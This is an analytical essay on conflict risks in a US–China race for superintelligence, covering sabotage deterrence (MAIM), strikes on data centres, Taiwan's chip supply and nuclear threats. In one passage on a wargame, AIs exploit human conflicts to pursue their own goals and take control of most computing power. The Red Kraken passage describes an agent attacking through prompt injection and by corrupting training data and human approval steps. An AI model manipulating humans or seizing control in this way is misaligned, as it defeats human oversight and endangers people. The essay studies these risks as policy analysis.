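Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a great power would see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would disable the project before it succeeded. The threatened power could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. Expecting this response should deter every government from making such a bid.

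The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens prevention rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation.

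MAIM is both a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whatever anyone advises and a recommendation that they make this danger more predictable. To do so, states should set out in advance what they would do at each stage, discuss red lines, and let each other verify what their projects are doing. They should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation.

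The incentive to sabotage an AI project depends on a rival fearing that the project will leave it powerless. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says he thinks this fear is exaggerated. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country absolute dominance. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also view the competition as gradual. In an earlier reply to other critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research without people, a process they call an intelligence recursion.

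Even if the fear is real, sabotage works only if the rival detects the bid in time and can stop it, and the victim does not respond with war.

A state that wants to stop a rival's project at the last safe moment has to know when that moment has come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that there is no clear red line, whereas everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. The leading state could also expand its computing power in steps too small to justify a response.

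In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that a nervous rival with poor information might attack too early. Mazarr later recalled that they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They name the intelligence recursion as a suitable red line and add that a vague line can deter too. For example, the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure must be to trigger a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

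The comparison with the power grid answers only half of the objection, by showing that a threat can work when nobody knows exactly where the line is. But everyone can see a blackout, while a company could cross the line into fully automated research without any outward sign. For a government, not knowing what its rival has already done is riskier than leaving its own threat vague.

David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to act on an earlier warning sign and would be more likely to attack a project that posed no immediate danger.

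Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that today's AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Data centers are huge and hard to hide, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is, by their account, remarkably lax. Defending all this would take time and money that a company could otherwise spend on research.

The damage has to last, though. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays the American project by at least six months, and notes that the United States might move its work underground or spread it across many sites. But a claim to have tampered with a model could be enough to stop an army from relying on it, so an attacker may not need to destroy anything.

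Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible on the scale required, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that whichever side reaches superintelligence before an attack could prevent it, which would give that side a veto over the arrangement.

Rehman and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a government may have little to lose by racing. It loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or races and is caught. In the formula for cheating on a treaty, L was the extra loss from being caught. Here L is zero, so sabotage would have to succeed every time to deter a government that wants to win. If sabotage succeeded 90 percent of the time, racing would still give the government a one-in-ten chance of winning, compared with no chance if it stopped.

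L is probably above zero, because a government that races spends a fortune on a project that its rival then wrecks, and it may also start a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to race, because protecting its project would slow it down. They also think its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But at that point MAIM would only slow the race and show who was to blame, rather than prevent it.

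The victim has to accept the sabotage, or at least respond without starting a war. Delaney thinks the United States would have strong reasons to settle. Most Americans want to avoid a nuclear war and don't much care about dominating China, and Beijing might offer to limit its own AI in return. But hawks could portray a settlement as surrender, and Washington might dismiss Beijing's warnings as a bluff because little action followed many of China's past "final warnings".

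The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the bid for dominance is the aggression and sabotage would be self-defense. They expect norms to change once governments understand the danger. That may happen, but an American president would have to accept China's view that the sabotage was self-defense while American data centers were failing.

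Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state will hesitate to build something it expects someone to sabotage, whoever that is. This is true of deterrence, but restraint after an attack does depend on attribution, because a victim that doesn't know who attacked it will guess. Robot Insurgency players wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was responsible, and they leaned toward harsher ones when they feared another attack. Anonymous sabotage by Russia could therefore easily start a fight between the United States and China.

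Intelligence Rising gives some further reason to doubt that the victim would show restraint, since cyberattacks near the end of a race often made things worse. But it isn't a fair test of MAIM, because teams typically attacked in secret without first agreeing on red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such agreements to avoid that kind of escalation.

Delaney puts numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American AI effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down:

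0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

Multiplying the figures is correct because each one assumes that the previous step has happened. But Delaney's second step requires attacks that cause a delay, so the calculation leaves out the case where the threat works perfectly and no attacks occur. The estimate could also be too high, because the chance of an American surrender is hard to judge from past events. It is best read as one careful analyst's view that MAIM is plausible but unlikely.

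### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

MAIM works only while projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney suggests that its supporters should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals see more and make a cyberattack more likely to succeed, so they would have less need for missiles.

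Leaving AI projects open to sabotage also makes theft easier, because thieves can use the same weaknesses as saboteurs. Stolen models were a frequent cause of trouble in the Intelligence Rising games. Terrorists might steal a model too, which would defeat Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping dangerous AI out of their hands. A project could try to guard the model closely while leaving the equipment around it exposed, but it is unclear whether that is practical, and a rival might not believe the project had done so.

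Several of MAIM's critics prefer to make projects hard to destroy. There is less reason to strike a project that a single attack can't stop. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse and protect its own systems so that an attacker could not expect to get away with it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

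Protecting an AI project against sabotage would reassure the state that owns it more than its rival. A country falling behind may fear a well-protected American project more than a vulnerable one, because it can no longer slow the project down quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. A government that still believed its survival was at stake would then have to accept its rival's lead or open fire.

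## Military strikes on data centers and chip plants

A government that fears its rival's AI project and can't sabotage it may consider bombing it. The purpose may be to delay the project, for example by wrecking the data center that is training a new model. It may be denial, keeping the rival from AGI for good or at least until the attacker has it too. Or the strike may be a signal, as when a team destroys one half-empty building to show that it could destroy the others.

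One missile might be enough to send a signal, and a dozen accurate strikes could cause a delay. Denial would require destroying most of the rival's data centers and the factories that could replace their chips. Hitting a data center stops work already under way, while hitting a chip plant reduces only the rival's future supply of chips. Losing a plant would barely affect a project a few months from AGI, but it would matter a great deal in a long race because a leading-edge plant takes years to build.

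A missile strike on a data center can't be blamed on the victim's own engineers or kept quiet by its government, as sabotage of a training run sometimes can. Satellites and radar usually show where a missile came from, technicians may have died, and the victim's leaders have to respond in front of their own public. They also have to decide quickly whether the missile was the whole attack or the start of a larger one.

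### Strikes in the games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitated Intelligence Rising, recall that in "quite a few" games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government acting with a company from its own country, such as China with Tencent or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft. The facilitators' example is a cyber operation against Alphabet, and they don't say how many of the attacks were physical.

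The main motive for strikes was fear of living under the winner's AI, which is why the facilitators value guarantees of autonomy so highly. They also report that the rival state sometimes attacked physically because the leading companies neglected safety. This was more common for China, in games where two American companies were racing each other and cutting corners. A guarantee of autonomy would not remove this motive, because a promise to respect China's independence does little to reassure a Chinese team that expects the winner to lose control of its AI.

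The facilitators say that military conflict never improved the ending, although pausing often did. Destroying a data center also forces a kind of pause, but they explain that teams lost researchers and safety work in the fighting and had a strong incentive to deploy hurriedly amid the confusion. A team under attack may switch on its system before the next strike instead of using the time to check it, as a team that paused by choice could.

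The rules and timing explain some of this finding. The facilitators decided how a bombardment affected safety research, and most attacks came near the end, when few turns were left for a delay to help. Games in which a team was desperate enough to attack were probably already going badly. The finding is decent evidence against last-minute strikes, but weak evidence about a strike two years earlier.

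In the AI Futures game with a cautious Chinese leadership, conventional missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's computing power. The player didn't report who fired them, whose data centers they hit or what provoked the attack. China is the obvious suspect, since it had failed to get a pause and regarded American dominance as unacceptable. But the Americans could also have struck first. The AIs could have encouraged the quarrel, since the player noticed that they used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

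The missiles didn't save the humans in that game, which the AIs won easily. The strikes may even have helped one of the AIs. According to a reply to the player's account, about five groups of AIs controlled some 90 percent of the world's computing power. If one group ran on 20 percent of the total and missiles destroyed 60 percent without touching its servers, it would have half of what was left.

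### When a strike looks worthwhile

In a hypothetical example, a state is behind in the race. Winning is worth 100 points to it and losing is worth nothing. It has a 20 percent chance of winning if it waits. A strike on the leader would raise that chance to 50 percent, but casualties, weapons used and expected retaliation would subtract 20 points.

Waiting: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Striking: 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

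The state should strike, and this would be true for any expected loss below 30 points. But it could easily underestimate the loss. A 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would lose it 1,000 points adds 10 points to the expected loss, which is enough to make waiting just as good.

Now suppose the leader guarantees the loser's autonomy, which makes losing worth 40 points, and a strike would void the guarantee. Waiting becomes much better:

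0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52

Striking is still worth 30. If a broken guarantee is worth nothing, waiting is better as long as the state sees more than about a 31 percent chance that the leader will keep its word.

Doubts about AGI can have a similar effect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country alone in having superintelligence would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning power that no other state could resist. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 percent. Suppose losing is worth nothing if the winner gains such an advantage and 80 points if it doesn't. The invented state's choices then look like this:

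| What the trailing state expects | Value of losing | Value of waiting | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner will certainly dominate | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| The winner will keep a guarantee unless attacked | 40 | 52 | 30 |
| The winner has a 50% chance of a decisive advantage | 40 | 52 | 50 |
| The winner has a 10% chance of a decisive advantage | 72 | 78 | 66 |

A state that thinks AGI might be decisive, but isn't sure, already has some reason to wait. Better defenses would strengthen that reason. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy includes developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which would make losing the race less frightening.

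The guarantee is the hard part. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a state that must either attack now or let the United States gain a decisive advantage. Call the cost of a war c and the loss from being dominated V. The United States is restrained today but has a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage. The other state waits only if

p ≤ c / V

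If the state loses 20 points from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate up to a 20 percent chance that American intentions change. The model assumes that an attack always stops the American project. If attacks worked only half the time, the limit would rise to 40 percent.

The model also implies that a leader cannot prevent a strike by sending an up-front costly signal of restraint. An aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early attack, because it expects to dominate its rivals later. It will therefore make any up-front sacrifice that a restrained leader would make, and the rival learns nothing from the signal. A penalty for later breaking a promise of restraint can work, but only if it outweighs everything the leader could gain from domination, and it is hard to see who would impose it after a decisive victory.

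Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would abuse it. If the rival gave each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it came true, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. That is below the 20 percent limit, so a fairly modest American effort might keep it there.

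### RAND's study of preventive attack

Whether real leaders would make this choice is the subject of a RAND study from 2025, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. An earlier working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same argument. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study considers four factors:

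1. What kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects.
2. How well the different preventive measures would work.
3. What those measures would cost.
4. Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

The first three appear in the calculation above. The fourth matters because a state that expects to fight in any case is choosing only when to fight. If the invented state thought waiting would only postpone a war with the same 20-point loss, waiting would be worth nothing and striking would still be worth 30. The study also counts excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict, so a state could reach this conclusion without expecting an invasion.

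RAND applied the factors to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It found that a state with AGI is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than another state is to attack to prevent one.

RAND considers a state with an AGI monopoly more likely to attack than a state without AGI. In Intelligence Rising, the trailing side attacked, but the attack RAND considers more likely could hardly occur there because the game ends when a team deploys radically transformative AI, before anyone has a monopoly to defend. RAND's ranking is plausible because a state with AGI knows that the technology works and may be able to use it to plan the attack and blunt the retaliation, while a state without AGI would have to start a war based on a forecast.

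The study finds the danger greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. In the Two Moonshots games of Predd and colleagues, belief in such a lead was also associated with more aggressive advice.

Many players of Intelligence Rising probably had such beliefs before the game began. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, at least 39 of the 43 games included people who were working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. The game also put a world-changing technology at the top of its technology tree. A cabinet of ministers who were skeptical of these beliefs would probably attack less often than the players did.

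Import AI warns that explaining the power of AGI to policymakers could make them more willing to attack. But keeping them uninformed is no safer, because a president who first learns about AGI from an emergency briefing will be just as frightened and will have less time to think.

Another RAND paper, which an Argentine website lists as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, points out that leaders who can't tell what AGI will do may feel great pressure to act, or may refuse to take a huge risk over a danger they can't measure.

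CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, includes military strikes on data centers among the extreme measures Washington should consider, even before China has AGI. He also wants agencies to determine what intelligence would justify an attack and to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness."

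Stokes is right that it is better to study the question before a crisis than during one. But his report also warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. A president ordering the strike would then have to rely on an intelligence estimate, which can be badly wrong, as with the false report about the Chinese ship earlier in 2026.

### Would a strike stop the project?

Suppose a project uses ten data centers of equal size, and each attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 percent. A strike that left one data center intact would still slow the project, since three months of remaining training would take two and a half years on the surviving chips.

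The victim would look for other chips, however. By CSIS figures, the United States has 14.3 million AI chips and China has 4.6 million. If an American project used 16 percent of the country's chips and lost them all, the remaining chips could replace them five times over, while a Chinese project that used half of China's chips could be replaced only once. The leading country clearly has more to fall back on, although moving a project would take time and chips scattered across many sites are less useful for a single training run.

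Retaliation could widen the gap. If each side destroyed three million of the other's chips, the American advantage would grow from about three to one to about seven to one. China would have to destroy far more chips than it lost to keep the ratio the same. It might still gain by hitting the one American project that mattered, but only if it knew where that project was and the Americans couldn't restart it elsewhere.

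Bombs also do little against a model that its owner has copied. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a copy stored in another city would survive the strike. Once training is finished, the attacker would have to leave the owner with too few chips to run the model anywhere, and running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it. Strikes therefore work best early, when it is least clear that the project will produce AGI.

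A strike may also convince the victim that it needs the technology. After Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program. An AI project could likewise move underground or spread out, and the attacker would then know less about it.

Mazarr makes a broader objection to mutual assured AI malfunction. He thinks the Cold War didn't become open war because each side could strike back after an attack, whereas a standing threat to bomb AI projects rewards the side that strikes first. He recommends dispersing and protecting AI systems and threatening retaliation. This is good advice for preventing strikes, but the threat of retaliation won't deter a rival that believes it is about to lose its independence anyway. Such a rival would also need some reason to think that losing the race is bearable.

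### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it targeted Amazon's facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

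The attack took two of the three data center zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline. It disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage. The disruption appears to have been local and limited, and by late on March 3 the company was reporting progress with repairs (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

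The same damage might set back an AI project more than a bank. A bank can often switch to a data center in another region, but a large training run usually depends on thousands of chips working closely together. If two drones knocked out the site, the project could lose weeks even though its files were safe. That delay would help the attacker if the race was nearly over but make little difference years earlier.

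The attacks are weak evidence about escalation, because the war had already started. American and Israeli forces had just killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran was retaliating against several neighboring countries as well as American bases. Washington and the Gulf governments were responding to all of this, not just to the attacks on the data centers. It is also unclear how much the sites mattered to the US government. Amazon didn't answer directly when DefenseScoop asked whether they handled American military work and whether anyone had been hurt.

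The owner and the territory belonged to different countries, which matters for AI crises because American companies also build data centers abroad. An attack on a data center in the Gulf would damage an American project without hitting American soil. A Chinese team looking for a limited strike might well choose that target over a data center in Virginia, and might be surprised if Washington saw no difference between the two.

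## Taiwan and the supply of chips

A Chinese team that wants to slow American AI without bombing data centers can target Taiwan, which makes most of the chips those data centers use. China claims the island, and the United States supplies it with weapons. In Intelligence Rising, most of the military moves that teams made before the endgame involved Taiwan or a naval blockade of China.

### Chips, sovereignty and American promises

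Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chip manufacturing at about 90 percent. "Advanced" here means the 3- to 5-nanometer generations that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use for their AI chips. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) gives a similar figure of more than 90 percent for the most advanced chips.

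This is the share of one company, though, and TSMC also has factories abroad. Taiwan itself had a lower share, 68 percent of advanced capacity in 2023, according to Semiconductor Digest, and that figure counts everything from the older 16-nanometer generation onward. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) measures TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips unrelated to AI. TSMC doesn't lead in everything. Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometer chips to market in early 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast TSMC's for the third quarter at the earliest.

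AI companies would still struggle without TSMC, partly because they need advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor production but more than 90 percent of its advanced packaging. If TSMC's processor factories closed, AI companies could try to outbid phone makers for the tenth of production that comes from other manufacturers, which would be nearly enough for them. But they would have to redesign their chips for another manufacturer, and they would still need TSMC's packaging lines.

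The dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty long predates AI. Nationalist forces retreated to the island as the Communists won the Chinese civil war, and ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that leaders in Beijing have vowed ever since to take control of it, by diplomacy or by force. The United States does not recognize Taiwan as a state and has no treaty obliging it to fight for the island. A 1979 law commits it to supplying defensive weapons, but it has generally left open whether it would also send troops, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

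In November 2026, the White House was still holding up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress had approved in January. President Trump had described the package as a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi proposed cooperation on AI and warned of great turbulence if Washington mishandled Taiwan. China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

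A game about AI therefore gives the Chinese team two reasons to move against Taiwan and the American team two reasons to resist. Neither team can easily tell which reason the other is acting on. For example, a blockade meant only to slow American laboratories would look to the American team just like the first stage of a conquest.

### Taiwan in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that computing power was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games of Intelligence Rising. In these games, the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's factories. American and other Western companies fell well behind because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere. China sometimes also restarted the captured factories and used their output for its own projects.

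The facilitators conclude that Taiwan was generally not a "game changer". Computing power can often be China's reason for invading even if the invasion doesn't decide who wins.

Losing Taiwan's chips can delay an American company substantially without changing who wins the race. Suppose the company needs 12 more months to reach radically transformative AI and its Chinese rival needs 24. If an invasion of Taiwan cuts off the chips and makes the American company take 50% longer, it finishes in 18 months and still wins. If the Chinese company needed only 15 months, the same delay would let it win. A late theft or a bad safety roll could also decide the ending, regardless of the chip supply.

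In most war games, an invasion of Taiwan would be the main event and would carry a risk of nuclear war. In Intelligence Rising it could be a side event, because it might use one of a team's two policy actions for the turn, and the ending depends heavily on what happens to the most advanced AI. The finding that Taiwan was rarely decisive is therefore about the race for AI, and gives no reason to think that a real invasion would matter less than planners fear.

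The games may also have understated the harm of losing Taiwan. The facilitators had assumed that TSMC's planned factories in Arizona would be producing by 2026 or 2027, but they later worried that production would not start until 2028 and that capacity would be small. The first Arizona plant began volume production at the end of 2024. The worry about capacity was better founded, since Arizona still makes far fewer advanced chips than Taiwan.

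### Why a month of production can become decisive

In the AI Futures game with a cautious Chinese leadership, Taiwan became much more important after the missile strikes on data centers. Its factories were producing no more than before, but their new chips made up a larger share of the world's remaining computing power.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 4 a month. A month's output is then 4 percent of the stock. If strikes leave only 20 units, the same output is 20 percent:

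4 / 100 = 4 percent

4 / 20 = 20 percent

The change matters most to the side that is behind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Suppose, then, that America has 72 of the 100 units and China has 10. If China captured the factories undamaged and kept all their output, while America got no new chips, China would draw level in about fifteen months:

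(72 − 10) / 4 = 15.5

Now suppose strikes have already destroyed 80 percent of each side's computing power, leaving America with 14.4 units and China with 2. China would then need about three months:

(14.4 − 2) / 4 = 3.1

A real capture would take much longer to produce chips for China. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and specialists, and their owners might disable them before Chinese troops arrived. Even a fully working factory would take time to deliver. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 weeks pass between making the processor and shipping the finished chip, so a production line starting afresh would ship nothing for almost four months.

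Unlike a capture, a blockade gives China no extra chips. If Taiwan's exports stopped, America would still have 72 units and China 10, and the gap would close only as fast as China's own factories could make chips. A blockade would give the Chinese team time to build up its industry, but it wouldn't help the team train a better model next month.

The figure of 4 percent a month is probably too low today. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which is almost 10 percent a month if growth was steady. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Chip shortages in Intelligence Rising could slow AI progress without stopping it, because laboratories kept the chips they already owned.

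Strikes on data centers can raise the stakes over Taiwan, though players tend to consider the two separately. A team that bombs its rival's data centers to delay a project makes Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to both sides, because whoever controls the next few months of production may control most of what can be rebuilt. A limited strike could therefore widen a conflict by giving each side a new reason to seize the island or to stop the other from using it.

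### Congress against Red Kraken

Red Kraken, the simulation that CSIS ran on July 21, 2026, opened in the summer of 2027 with a Taiwan crisis already under way. China's military was holding the largest of a series of exercises around the island, effectively putting it under quarantine. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need in order to mobilize. The members of Congress had to protect those networks. The AI agent playing Beijing had the goal of delaying the American deployment and causing political trouble for the administration at home.

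Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The five traditional targets were ports, ship tracking, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were stolen credentials, misinformation, false sensor data, logistics software and prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into material that an AI system reads. A side won at a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

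The Americans first spread their defenses between the old and new kinds of target. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.

On the second move, the Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, as well as logistics software and the technology companies that connect shippers, ports and government customers. The military depends on many of these contractors.

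By the third move, the agent was attacking AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo, which the Americans had left undefended. It now aimed to corrupt the information people use to make decisions, and its targets included the tools' training data and the steps at which a human approves a shipment.

CSIS explains that the attacks were meant more to cause delay than to do permanent damage. A few days can matter when troops and ammunition have to reach a port, and senior officials may spend those days arguing about whether Beijing is sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. But that uncertainty could also hurt Beijing, because an American president who can't tell a brief disruption from an opening attack may decide it's safer to assume an attack.

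The rules made it fairly easy for the agent to look clever. It chose targets in response to the American defenses, which is a large advantage for an attacker. Suppose each side had 30 tokens to place on ten targets. If the Americans put three on every target, the agent could win any five by putting six on each. If they put ten on each of three targets, it could win the other seven with three tokens apiece and have nine left over. A simple program with no knowledge of China could find weakly defended targets in the same way.

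The single run was still useful because it showed one way for attacks on ports and software to work together, and the members of Congress saw which targets they had neglected. But one run isn't enough to estimate how often Beijing would choose this plan. By the calculation used earlier for repeated exercises, a move absent from one run could still occur in as many as 95 percent of runs.

CSIS also believes the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. Showing that would require comparing the agent's choices with those of Chinese officials, or at least of people who know them well. The exercise did show that the agent could adapt to its opponents, which is a different skill.

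### A likely trigger or a familiar crisis

Taiwan may keep coming up because a race for AI really would lead to a crisis there, because designers and players draw on the crisis between the United States and China that they already know, or both.

Several of the games were built around Taiwan, including Red Kraken, the Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game and the CNAS semiconductor game, so they can't show whether players would have turned to Taiwan on their own. Intelligence Rising is better evidence because its Chinese teams could do almost anything.

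But the people on the China teams were mostly not Chinese. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore, and the rest were elsewhere in Europe or fully online. Many players felt less comfortable playing China than playing a Western government. A British student playing China may well invade Taiwan because he has read that China wants to. The players also tended to know a lot about AI, so they would have understood why TSMC matters.

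A crisis over Taiwan can also escalate for reasons unrelated to AI. Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* describes a 2026 simulation at George Mason University in which graduate students played out a Chinese quarantine of the island that turned into a direct attack. The American and Japanese teams moved cautiously because each was unsure whether the other would act. The Chinese team took this as weakness and kept pushing until the two allies retaliated, and the fighting went well beyond what the Chinese team had wanted. The scenario did not include a race for AGI. If an AI game ends in a similar war, the race may have triggered a war caused mainly by the older dispute over Taiwan.

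The players' reliance on familiar scenarios may be partly realistic, however. China regularly holds large military drills around Taiwan, and American and Chinese officials have spent decades preparing for a war there. In a crisis, they may turn to existing plans, as the players did.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the briefing in half the games to place the world's leading chip plants in Canada, leaving everything else about Taiwan the same. If Chinese teams invaded Taiwan as often in those games as in the others, computing power could hardly be their main reason.

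Real chip production is also moving out of Taiwan, though slowly. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona while Washington presses Taiwan to shift more production there. The research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of advanced chip output to fall to about 55 percent by 2030, according to SemiMedia. That would make a blockade less damaging to American AI. It could also make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan, which might embolden a Chinese leader who noticed.

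On this evidence, Taiwan is a likely place for an AI crisis to spread, but the case that one would start there is weaker. A Chinese government that only wanted to slow American laboratories could try sabotage first, at far less risk than invading Taiwan. The danger of an invasion would be greater if Beijing came to believe that American AI would soon make the island impossible to take. It would then have a motive to invade while it still could, even if Taiwan made no advanced chips.

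## Nuclear threats and nuclear use

A war over Taiwan or a missile attack on data centers would set two nuclear powers against each other, and either government could make use of its nuclear weapons long before it fired one. It could put them on alert by making them readier to use, for example by moving bombers to forward bases. It could threaten its rival by stating what the rival must do or stop doing to avoid an attack. It could stage a demonstration, which is a test launch or an explosion in an empty place, to show that the weapons work and that it is willing to use them. Finally, it could attack a target, which could be anything from a single warship to a capital city.

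Reports on games sometimes group nuclear alerts, threats, demonstrations and attacks together as nuclear escalation, which makes it hard to tell how close the players came to a nuclear war. A government can cancel an alert the next day, but an alert looks like preparation for an attack and makes accidents more likely. A leader may make a threat without intending to carry it out. A demonstration proves that a leader will explode a weapon, but not that she would use one on a city. Only an attack crosses the threshold that players in the Berlin games were very reluctant to cross.

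### Why a state might threaten nuclear war over AGI

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American project is months from AGI. Beijing expects AGI to let the United States find and destroy China's nuclear forces, after which China could not refuse any American demand. Sabotage has failed, and conventional missiles can't reach enough data centers. Beijing therefore announces that it will use nuclear weapons unless the training stops. Washington believes the threat because it thinks China has nothing left to lose, and it stops the training.

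Several writers have made parts of this argument. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies the preventive motive to a state that is far behind, and *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* adds that states facing permanent subordination may consider nuclear options. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that mutual assured destruction stops deterring a state that considers losing its sovereignty worse than being destroyed. Hastings-Woodhouse advises any government AGI project to have a detailed plan in case a nuclear-armed rival threatens military action, including nuclear strikes. Such a plan is sensible even if the threat is unlikely.

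The most disputed claim is that AGI would deprive China of its nuclear deterrent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, as the central pillar of deterrence. Fearon doubted that AGI could remove it, and Delaney thinks even superintelligence would struggle to. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons are fairly primitive and so offer little to hack, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's sound carries, no matter how capable the AI trying to detect it.

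AI Frontiers puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of them and missile defenses stopped nine in ten of the rest, three would still get through:

600 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3

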